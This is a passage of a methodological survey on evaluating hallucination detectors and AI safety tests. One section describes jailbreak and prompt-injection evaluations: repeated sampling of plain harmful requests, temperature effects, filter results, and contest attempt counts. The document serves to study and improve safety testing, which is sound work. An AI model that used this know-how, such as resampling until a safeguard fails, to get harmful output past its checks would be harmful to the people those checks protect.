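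Results for Llama 3.2 3B suggest that the implementation of P(True) matters. Ciosek and colleagues measured 0.414 with this model on SVAMP. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, measured 0.394 to 0.510 with the same model on three reasoning datasets, but 0.680 to 0.729 with Qwen2.5 7B. But in the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.2 3B assigned to "False" and got an average of 0.758 on SVAMP and the GSM8K maths problems. The prompts, answers and labels differ between these experiments, so the cause is unclear, but the model's probabilities can apparently be much more informative than the 0.414 result implies.

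Reporting conventions can hide this kind of failure. Liu and colleagues note that papers conventionally report AUROC between 50 and 100 percent, but they chose to show lower values in their own results. If a paper reverses any detector that scores below 50, a score of 39.4 becomes 60.6 and looks like a modest success. OpenHalDet may follow that convention, since many scores in its main table are within a point of 50 and none are below it.

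### Getting more from each sample

The Bayesian estimate in the table is Ciosek and colleagues' own method. Discrete semantic entropy treats the share of sampled answers with each meaning as the model's true probability of that meaning, which is a poor assumption after two or three answers. The Bayesian method starts with a prior belief about the probabilities of the meanings, updates it with each answer, and reports the expected entropy under the updated belief.

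Suppose there are K possible meanings, and meaning *j* has appeared c_j times in N answers. With a prior weight of α for each meaning, the expected entropy is

ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] · ψ(α + c_j + 1),

where the sum runs over the meanings and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The paper's experiments use α = 0.5. With two possible meanings, two matching answers give an estimate of 0.33, where the discrete formula gives 0. Two different answers give 0.55 instead of 0.69. The Bayesian estimates are less extreme because two answers are weak evidence.

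This correction alone can't raise AUROC at two samples, because agreement and disagreement still produce one value each, and the correction doesn't change which is higher. The improvement at two samples comes from using the probabilities of the generated answers. If the model gave the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.95, because other wordings can only add to it. With one other possible meaning, the entropy could then be at most about 0.20. The method rules out any meaning probabilities that violate these lower bounds, so it can distinguish questions after a single sample.

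The number of meanings, K, is unknown in practice, so the method uses 200 training questions to estimate how often each value of K occurs. The adaptive version keeps sampling while the posterior variance of the entropy is too high.

Ciosek and colleagues report that, averaged across datasets, their method needs 59 percent as many samples as the original semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. That is about six samples instead of ten, and up to 30 entailment checks instead of 90.

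The Bayesian estimate has the greatest advantage when samples are scarce. Averaged over the 12 combinations, it leads the discrete version by 7.1 points at two samples and 1.6 at five. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the discrete version is slightly ahead at nine samples, by 0.704 to 0.698. The Bayesian estimate also needs answer probabilities, which the discrete version doesn't. There is therefore less reason to use it with ten samples than with three.

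### New detectors and their sampled baselines

Liu and colleagues used the baseline scores above to test two new detectors, NCI and fDBD. Both use the model's internal activity while it writes a single answer, so neither needs extra samples. NCI measures how closely that activity aligns with the model's most likely next token, and fDBD measures how much it would have to change for the model to predict a different token. The main comparison gives SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy three samples each, far fewer than in their original papers.

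An appendix tests whether three samples were too few for SelfCheckGPT. For Llama 3.2 3B on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC is 66.0 with three samples, 65.5 with five and 66.5 with ten. NCI scores 74.4 and fDBD 75.8, so using more samples doesn't close the gap in this setting.

But AQuA was one of the settings where more samples were least likely to change the winner, because fDBD already led by almost ten points. The close results are on GSM8K, where fDBD led SelfCheckGPT by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen. With Qwen, SelfCheckGPT at three samples scored slightly higher than NCI. Rerunning GSM8K with 10 or 20 samples would be a harder test of the new detectors.

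Liu and colleagues did not rerun semantic entropy, which trailed fDBD by 7 to 12 points. In experiments by Ciosek and colleagues, length-normalised semantic entropy gained an average of 5.3 points when the number of samples rose from three to nine. A gain of that size would leave fDBD ahead in all six settings. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion about semantic entropy.

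The form of the answers may matter more than their number. With five samples from Llama 3.2 3B, Ciosek and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.860 for discrete semantic entropy on SVAMP. Li and colleagues, also with five samples, report an average of 0.516 for semantic entropy on SVAMP and GSM8K. OpenHalDet's prompts call for step-by-step solutions to these problems. Two correct solutions can use different steps, so an entailment check may put them in different groups. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak sampled baselines in their experiments.

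If that explanation is right, the solution is to compare only the final answers, as self-consistency does. On GSM8K and AQuA, the share of samples that reach the same final answer would be a simple and probably stronger baseline, but Liu and colleagues do not include it.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports its sampled baseline at two budgets in the main results. The task is to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a set of entities and the relations between them. The KG-Guard detector is a small trained network that classifies each entity in the model's answer as right or wrong. The baseline, adapted from SelfCheckGPT, asks the model the same question five or ten more times and scores each entity by how often the new answers leave it out.

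The table gives F1 scores on three sets of questions. The last row flags every entity without examining it.

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 5 samples | 58.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Flag everything | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

On PUGG, a set of Polish questions, KG-Guard beats the baseline when the baseline uses five samples but loses when it uses ten. A table with only the five-sample results would have ranked KG-Guard first on that dataset. On WebQSP, increasing the baseline from five samples to ten brings it only 2.3 points closer to KG-Guard, and it remains more than 20 points behind.

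The evidence for a change of winner on PUGG is weak. KG-Guard's score varied with a standard deviation of 1.0 over three training runs, and the baseline ran only once. F1 also separates the detectors poorly here, since flagging everything scores within two points of the best result. The baseline wins by making ten more calls to a large model, while KG-Guard makes none. Someone choosing a detector might still prefer KG-Guard on PUGG if there are enough labelled examples to train it.

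### When more samples also means more distortions

A detector's results at different sample counts are harder to interpret when the sample count is tied to another feature of the method. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) tests detectors for models that answer questions about medical images. The model gives one answer at low temperature, *n* answers about the original image and *n* about distorted copies of it. The paper recommends a moderate budget, with *n* at about 10 to 15.

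The model writes 21 answers when *n* = 10 and 31 when *n* = 15. Increasing *n* also adds distorted images, so a better score could come from more samples or from a wider range of distortions. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments change both together.

The same design affects comparisons between detectors at equal *n*. Semantic entropy uses only the *n* answers about the original image. VASE, the most reliable detector according to the paper, compares those answers with the *n* answers about distorted images, so it uses twice as many. To test whether the distortions help, one could compute semantic entropy from 20 answers about the original image and compare it with VASE at *n* = 10. Drawing several answers for each of a fixed set of distorted images would measure the effect of sample count separately.

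### Reading a table with one sample count

A table with one sample count supports a ranking at that count. Whether the ranking would hold at another count depends on the size of the lead and on how much each detector could still gain. Averaged over the 12 combinations of Ciosek and colleagues, length-normalised semantic entropy has these AUROCs:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
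| Average AUROC | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.785 |

A single-sample detector that leads semantic entropy by four points when semantic entropy uses three samples could easily fall behind when it uses nine. The same lead at five samples would be more likely to hold, since going from five to nine adds only two points on average. These gains were measured on question answering with three models and may not apply elsewhere; SelfCheckGPT gained almost nothing on AQuA.

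OpenHalDet gives every sampled detector five answers. For Llama 3.2 3B on question answering, perplexity has an average AUROC of 71.24 and semantic entropy 65.96, a gap that more samples would probably not close. One version of SelfCheckGPT scores 71.20, so a few more samples could put it ahead of perplexity. Perplexity would still be the sensible choice for someone who can't make the extra calls.

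Plotting detection performance against the number of samples would replace these guesses with measurements, and even two or three points would help. The most useful points are the new detector's sample budget, the sample count in the baseline's original paper, and a larger count to check whether the baseline is still improving. If computation is limited, the extra points should go to the comparisons where the detectors' scores are closest, because they are most likely to change the ranking there.

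## Attack success rates counted over many attempts

Unequal numbers of attempts also distort safety testing. Researchers test a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. They usually report an attack success rate, which is normally the share of goals (harmful requests) achieved, not the share of attacks that work. A researcher may try each goal once or hundreds of times. The one-attempt success rate is the share of goals that a method achieves with one try each. The at-least-one-of-K success rate is the share it achieves at least once in K tries, and it rises with K just as recall does when a detector flags an item on any of K calls. Papers often call both the "attack success rate".

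### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a certain kind of goal under certain conditions. They argue that comparing two rates can show which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own probability accurately.

Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Nobody would accept the result as evidence for the new treatment, however large the difference or the number of patients, because the two rates measure different things. The same is true of the rate of at least one success in 50 attempts and the success rate for a single attempt.

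Published papers sometimes use the same label for different success rates. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one version of an attack works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best version. If an attack has three versions and each works on a different third of the goals, the "Top-1" rate is 100 percent by the first definition and 33 percent by the second.

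### One response against 392

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack. They drew 392 responses per goal for their own method, eight at each of 49 settings of the model's sampling parameters, and one per goal for GCG. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses, and a judge decided whether it was a success.

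Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model to pick a response gave only slightly lower success rates than having the judge check every response, so 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. A request that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures which method is more effective. GCG produces 500 successive versions of each prompt, so a fairer test would judge one response to each of 392 versions.

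Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Most of the apparent benefit of the more random settings therefore came from counting a request as a success if any of its many attempts succeeded.

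The two rates can diverge like this because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, so both rates are 0.20. If at a higher temperature the 20 succeed 80 percent of the time and the other 80 succeed 5 percent of the time, the one-attempt rate is still 0.20, but the at-least-one-of-49 rate is 0.94. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of shift in their data. Success became less likely on many requests, while fewer requests had almost no chance of success. On the smaller 7B model, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may matter more there.

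The success rate for single attempts isn't enough to calculate the rate over many attempts, because successes may be spread evenly across goals or concentrated on a few. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads during a task. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1 percent of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0 percent.

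### Asking the plain request again

A jailbreak tested over K attempts needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. The simplest is the resampled baseline, which repeats the unmodified request K times. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per goal, but tried the plain request only once per goal. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain request scored 0.31 and the best method scored 0.88.

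When Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. Most of the other published methods had scored below 0.6 on this model. The gap between 0.83 and the best method's 0.88 doesn't measure what that method adds, because they used a different judge and a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings. But the method's 57-point gain over a single plain request is clearly a poor measure of what it adds too.

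Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each. The table compares the results with those from one attempt per request in their main experiment.

| How success was decided | One attempt | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
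| The response contains no listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 judge with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | – | about 42% |

After a single attempt, the model appears to refuse all of these requests. With repeated attempts, every judge finds some successes, though the success rate varies widely between judges. The phrase check accepted incoherent text, so its 100 percent is not credible. Under the Qwen3 judge, none of the eight jailbreaks in the main experiment achieved more than 30 percent of the goals on this model. Plain repetition achieved 50 percent, but with at least four times as many responses per goal.

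Changing the budget can also reverse which of two jailbreaks has the higher success rate. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 64 percent for a method with up to 25 responses per goal and 32 percent for one with a single response. When both were allowed up to five responses per goal, the first method scored 16 percent and the second 66 percent. The change also cut the first method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

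### When the judge is wrong

Equal attempts make two rates comparable in principle, but the judge can still measure them badly. Let α be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true and false positive rates, counting a successful attack as a positive. For one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models, both with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.46 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. From these figures, the judge's TPR and FPR work out to 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each model would not reveal the problem.

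The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge measured 24 percent attack success against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge measured 64 percent against Haiku and 36 percent against Sonnet. Judging errors can also favour one kind of attack. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks scored 96.0 percent by the refusal-phrase check and 2.7 percent by the Qwen3 judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses selected for review restated the request without answering it.

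The test requests may also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from Chu and colleagues' test set. They concluded that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. A model should answer harmless requests, so counting those answers as successes raises the rate for every attack without showing any weakness in the model.

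Repetition compounds the judge's false positives. Suppose a model never complies, and the judge wrongly labels 1 percent of its responses as successes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395.

The judge's verdicts therefore give a success rate of 39.5 percent, even though no attempt has broken the model. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should validate the whole procedure, including the selection among many responses, and not just the judge's verdicts on single responses.

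This is close to a worst case because it assumes independent errors, and judges often repeat a mistake on the same item. If this judge always erred on the same 1 percent of requests and never on the rest, the reported rate would stay at 1 percent regardless of the number of attempts. The beta distribution used earlier to model repeated judge errors gives rates in between. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same request, the reported rate is about 16 percent.

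*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice when it compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every response, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But flagged responses are the ones that determine an at-least-one rate. The paper also found that an attack with up to 10,000 attempts per goal benefited particularly from false positives. It recommends correcting for the judge's precision and collecting several flagged responses per goal.

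*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than a single attempt. Most of its successful repeated runs contained several harmful responses, and a goal counts as a false success only if every flagged response is a mistake. With a precision of 70 percent and independent errors, the chance of a false success is 30 percent for a goal with one flagged response and about 3 percent for a goal with three. Repeated sampling is therefore most prone to false successes when the model rarely complies, because the few flagged responses are then more likely to be mistakes.

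### Comparing defences and filters

A good defence makes real successes rare, so false positives can hide much of its benefit. Suppose an undefended model eventually complies with half of the requests and never with the rest, and a defence reduces that share to a tenth. With 50 attempts and the judge from the earlier example, the measured rate falls from about 0.70 to 0.46. The defence removes 80 percent of the real successes, but the measured rate drops by only 35 percent.

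The attacker should get the same number of attempts with and without the defence, and both success rates are worth reporting. Anthropic did this when testing a filter that checks a model's tool results for planted instructions, giving the attacker 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model | Successful attempts, without and with the filter | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with the filter |
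|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 17.44%, 4.11% | 38, 26 |
| Claude Opus 5, extended thinking | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5, extended thinking | 0.45%, 0.41% | 8, 11 |

For Opus 4.8, the filter cut successful attempts by 76 percent but the number of breached scenarios by only 32 percent. The filter would seriously hinder an attacker with one try, but a persistent attacker would still succeed in most scenarios. For Mythos 5, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Chance could explain that, since the rates correspond to about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts.

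The more relevant rate depends on how many times an attacker can try. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. With results at several values of K, readers can pick the one that fits their system, but few developers publish them. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of prompt injection attacks grew with the number of attempts.

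The number of attempts before the first success is another useful measure. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt-injection contest, successful teams needed on average 89 attempts against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language-model judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so a filter that defeats most teams could look weak if the few that succeed do so quickly.

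Contest teams also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a tester who writes a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. To measure the success rate of such a campaign, the tester must start again several times without carrying over any information.

Researchers testing a defence also need to repeat the plain request, both with and without the defence. A filter that recognises altered prompts might stop every known jailbreak and still let a plain request through on the fortieth attempt. If the researchers store the verdict on every attempt, readers can calculate either rate at any smaller K. Otherwise the results can be ambiguous, as Kaur describes in the case of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The report counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts,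 but five responses had been sampled for each prompt. If a case meant at least one harmful response, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

### When one failure is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests that produce rates for comparison. Much adversarial testing instead aims to find out whether a failure can happen at all, or to discover unexpected kinds of failure. A developer who finds one working attack can start fixing the weakness without knowing how often the attack succeeds, provided the success is real.

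Kaur calculates how the value of a single failure as evidence depends on the harm rates being compared. Suppose a test of 520 independent prompts is used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. A clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, whereas exactly one failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so the failure is the stronger evidence. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, a clean result is almost 14 times as likely at the lower rate. A clean test can therefore be good evidence against common failures, but a test of this size provides little evidence about rare ones.

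## Rerunning the baseline on the same model, responses and labels

Researchers often copy a baseline's score from the paper that introduced it. That score depends on the paper's model, prompts, responses and labels, and changing any of these can change AUROC by more than a typical new method improves it. Giving the baseline and the new method the same number of calls does not correct for this.

### What comes with a copied score

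Li and colleagues list the widely varying conditions under which the detectors in their OpenHalDet benchmark were originally tested. SelfCheckGPT was first tested on biographies written by GPT-3, semantic entropy on answers by LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models, and P(True) on Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Another method, CCS, was first tested on tasks such as classifying film reviews and only later used to detect hallucinations.

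The choice of model matters most for detectors that examine a model's own answers. A new model makes different mistakes and assigns different probabilities, so both the detector and its task change. For example, the P(True) detector scored between 0.461 and 0.731 across models in Ciosek and colleagues' experiments. One model name may also cover several releases, sizes and levels of numerical precision.

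Prompts and decoding settings change the samples that a detector compares. Li and colleagues format each prompt with the model's own chat template. They sample at temperature 1.0 from the most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. An older paper may have used a lower temperature, which makes sampled answers agree more often.

Two papers that name the same dataset may still use different responses, because they may have picked different questions or had different models answer them. One paper may label the responses with a word-matching rule and another with a language model. Papers also treat answers such as "I don't know" differently. Li and colleagues exclude them, but a labeller with only two categories has to mark them right or wrong.

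### A gain that comes from the model

Suppose a team tests a new detector on a new model and gets an AUROC of 0.82. The baseline's published AUROC, measured on an older model, is 0.70, so the team reports a gain of 0.12. Running both methods on both models gives the two missing numbers, the baseline's AUROC on the new model and the new detector's AUROC on the older one.

| | Old model | New model |
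|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| New method | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Moving the baseline to the new model adds 0.10, and switching to the new method then adds 0.02. In the other order, the method adds 0.01 and the model adds 0.11. Either way, the new method accounts for only 0.01 or 0.02 of the reported 0.12.

OpenHalDet reports scores for two trained detectors that use a model's internal activity. SAPLMA learns from labels for the model's answers, and SEP predicts semantic entropy without drawing samples. On question answering, SAPLMA averages 81.0 with Llama 3.1 8B and SEP averages 65.8 with Llama 3.2 3B. Copying that SEP score as the baseline for SAPLMA's 8B result would suggest a lead of 15 points. When both detectors run on the same model, SAPLMA leads by 10 points on the 3B model and ties with SEP at 81.0 on the 8B model. Even a correct comparison on the smaller model would therefore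 be a poor guide to the larger one.

### How to rerun a baseline

A rerun has five steps:

1. Run the baseline on its original model and data, and check that the score matches the published one within sampling error.
2. Move both the baseline and the new method to the new model, with the same prompt format and precision.
3. Have the new model answer the test questions afresh, and store the answers along with any extra samples.
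4. Label each answer once, without looking at either method's score.
5. Score both methods on the same stored answers and labels.

The first step catches mistakes in the code. Without it, a low score on the new model could mean that the baseline transfers badly or that the team implemented it badly, and either would make the new method look better. If the published score is 0.70 and the rerun gives 0.55, the team should find the cause before going further.

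After the third step, the team should count the right and wrong answers. If a stronger model makes very few errors, or a weak one gets almost nothing right, the test may be unable to separate two detectors. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.05 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, but about 0.12 with 5 right and 195 wrong.

OpenHalDet stores each response with its samples, token probabilities and internal activity, so someone with a new detector can usually evaluate it without generating the answers again.

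### When the old model has gone or changed

If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can no longer fill in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, so it loses that check on its code. It can still fill in the right-hand column, which is enough to compare the methods on the new model.

The team can replace that check in two ways. If the original researchers released their samples, the team can run its own scoring code on them. Discrete semantic entropy, for instance, needs only the sampled answers and the entailment checks, so the team doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answers. The team can also reproduce the baseline on another model from the original paper whose weights are still available. The old published score can stay in the results table as background, in a separate row that names its model, but the team should not subtract it from any other score.

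A model served through an API can also change while its name stays the same. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) list the dated version of GPT-4o, which is more useful to a later reader than the name alone. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) chose open-weight models as baseline judges to protect their results from "proprietary API changes".

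Open weights solve this problem only if the paper identifies them exactly. The *CourtGuard* appendix lists Llama-3-70B as the model behind the baseline judges but Llama-3.3-70B as one of the models behind the new method. These are different models, although the appendix may just be using the names loosely.

A team can check for silent model changes by rerunning a fixed set of prompts during the project, but it first needs to measure how much the replies vary when the model hasn't changed. Yorke's unchanged GPT-4.1 judge gave a different outcome on 21.2 percent of 500 prompts, so a similar rate a month later would not indicate a new version. With 500 prompts, the later rate would have to differ by about five percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Alternating runs of the baseline and the new method, instead of running one in March and the other in June, also helps because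 any model change then affects both.

### An audit in which the ranking reversed

Mittal and Mittal tested whether a ranking of detectors carries over from one small model to another. They gave the same 200 TriviaQA questions to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, both run at 4-bit precision, a compressed format common on phones and laptops. Token margin, one of the four detectors, uses the model's probabilities for its answer, adjusted for length. The table shows the AUROCs.

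| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy ranks last on Llama and first on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models.

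With only four detectors, the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four detectors can be ranked in 24 ways, and eight of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings would therefore produce a correlation this strong a third of the time. Even a perfect reversal would occur by chance 1 time in 24.

The order also depends on two near-ties. SelfCheckGPT leads token margin by 0.005 on Llama, and semantic entropy leads token margin by 0.005 on Qwen. Swapping the first pair changes the correlation from −0.80 to −0.40, and swapping both pairs changes it to zero.

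Such small gaps mean little here because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only five. Each correct Qwen answer determines a fifth of the AUROC. Moving one of them by 35 places among the 195 wrong answers would change a detector's AUROC by as much as the gap between the best and worst detectors.

The accuracies of 6.0 and 2.5 percent are suspiciously low. The labeller checked for an exact match with the reference answer, with word overlap as a fallback, and may have rejected right answers that the models gave in full sentences. If so, the "correct" class would consist mostly of very short answers. These also tend to match their resamples word for word, which would make the lexical baseline look better than it is. Reading 50 of the rejected answers would show whether this happened.

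OpenHalDet offers a larger test on the same dataset. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT, perplexity (which is close to token margin), lexical similarity and semantic entropy finish in that order with each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Three random orders would all match once in 576 times.

Other rankings in OpenHalDet do change with the model. On question answering, perplexity beats self-evaluation, the benchmark's version of P(True), by 2.8 and 4.4 points with these two Llama models, but trails it by 10.2 and 6.7 points with Qwen3 8B and 14B. Mittal and Mittal advise engineers to retest detectors on the model they plan to ship, and this reversal supports that advice better than their own experiment does.

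### Safety judges on one underlying model

A safety judge decides whether another model's response is harmful, so researchers can give every judge the same stored responses and change only the judge's method. Two recent studies do this, although neither fully matches budgets.

Lin and colleagues tested a debate in which a critic looks for safety violations, a defender answers the critic, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. Before the debate, the system picks five safety issues relevant to the case, which both sides must address. The test set contains 11,100 human-labelled responses, drawn from 100 harmful goals, 12 kinds of attack and 11 target models. The main comparison is with JailJudge, an earlier system that combines several judging agents.

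The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Costs are in ten-thousandths of a dollar per response.

| Underlying model | JailJudge: kappa | JailJudge: cost | Debate: kappa | Debate: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.433 | 2.51 | 0.523 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.512 | 2.71 | 0.644 | 2.67 |
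| Qwen3 8B | 0.563 | 4.58 | 0.653 | 4.05 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.555 | 4.30 | 0.733 | 4.13 |

Debate has a higher kappa than JailJudge on all four models and never costs more, so neither the model nor a larger budget explains its lead. On a second dataset, with Qwen3 14B, Debate's kappa is again higher, 0.684 to 0.601, but it costs 8 percent more.

The comparison with a single judge is less complete. Lin and colleagues ran two one-call judges on the same models, and debate beat both, but they did not run the judges enough times to match debate's cost. They also tested a simpler version that leaves out debate, issue selection and the clean-up steps. With Qwen3 14B, it has a kappa of 0.520 and costs 0.60, so the full system costs as much as nearly seven runs of it.

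Running the single judge seven times probably would not close the 21-point gap. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 judges repeat their own errors almost every time, so extra votes add little. Kappa also depends on the score at which a response counts as harmful, and a better threshold for the single judge might narrow the gap. Averaging its scores over seven runs and comparing AUROCs would test both possibilities.

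*CourtGuard* also uses debate, but its agents must support their arguments with passages retrieved from written safety policies. Suleymanov and colleagues compared it with simpler judges on 1,785 responses from eight datasets. An ordinary judge gives a score from 1 to 10, and a reasoning judge explains its view before scoring. The table gives F1 over all the responses, and its call counts leave out retrieval.

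| Judge | Calls | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 1 | 0.412 | 0.801 |
| Reasoning judge | 1 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| Combined verdict of three judges | 3 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| *CourtGuard*, one round | 3 | 0.806 | 0.839 |
| *CourtGuard*, two rounds | 5 | 0.827 | 0.845 |

The ordinary judge shows how misleading a copied score could be. Its F1 is 43 points below *CourtGuard*'s when the judge runs on Llama and *CourtGuard* runs on GPT-OSS, but only 4 points below when both run on GPT-OSS. The judge did badly on Llama partly because 225 of its verdicts were unreadable. It also flags a response only if the response scores the full 10, a rule that caught 76 percent of harmful responses with GPT-OSS but 29 percent with Llama. A threshold that works for one model can fail for another, so a rerun should include choosing the threshold again.

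*CourtGuard* has no clear lead when the methods make the same number of calls. With three calls each, it ties with the three combined judges on GPT-OSS and trails them by 2.6 points on Llama. Its two-round version makes five calls and still scores slightly below a single reasoning judge on Llama. Matching token counts instead of calls would probably favour the simpler judges further, because the debaters read policy passages and one another's arguments.

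*CourtGuard* does much better on a separate set of 795 responses that three people labelled using a written safety policy. With GPT-OSS, its F1 is 0.900, compared with 0.751 for the reasoning judge. But the reasoning judge did not have access to the policy, which *CourtGuard* could consult. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a related model trained to apply a policy given in its prompt, also scores 0.900 without a debate. The policy text may therefore explain most of the lead. Running the reasoning judge on GPT-OSS with the policy in its prompt would test this.

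### Datasets that contain the answer

Comparing two detectors on the same model, responses and labels can still be meaningless if the data are faulty. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a correct and an invented answer. A detector can therefore learn how the wording of the two answers differs without learning anything about the model's uncertainty.

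To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the words of the invented and reference answers. Its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, it is about 0.50. Differences in this baseline's score explain 81 percent of the variation in the detectors' AUROCs on the first four datasets and 8 percent on the other two.

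The word-based baseline uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not have, so it is a test of the data and not a rival method. A high baseline score doesn't prove that a particular detector relies on wording, but it means that the dataset can't rule that out. A score of 0.95 on HaluEval therefore doesn't establish that a detector does more than compare words.

On HaluBench, most of the methods scored near chance. The exceptions, SAPLMA and DRIFT, reached about 0.91. Both learn from labelled examples of the model's internal activity, and DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that faulty datasets explain much of the field's reported progress.

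### Text that another model wrote

The near-chance results may also have occurred because the models seem to have read stored responses that other models had written. *PARALLAX* describes the responses in RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated, but it gives only one count of faulty and sound responses for each dataset, even though it tested twelve models on HaluBench.

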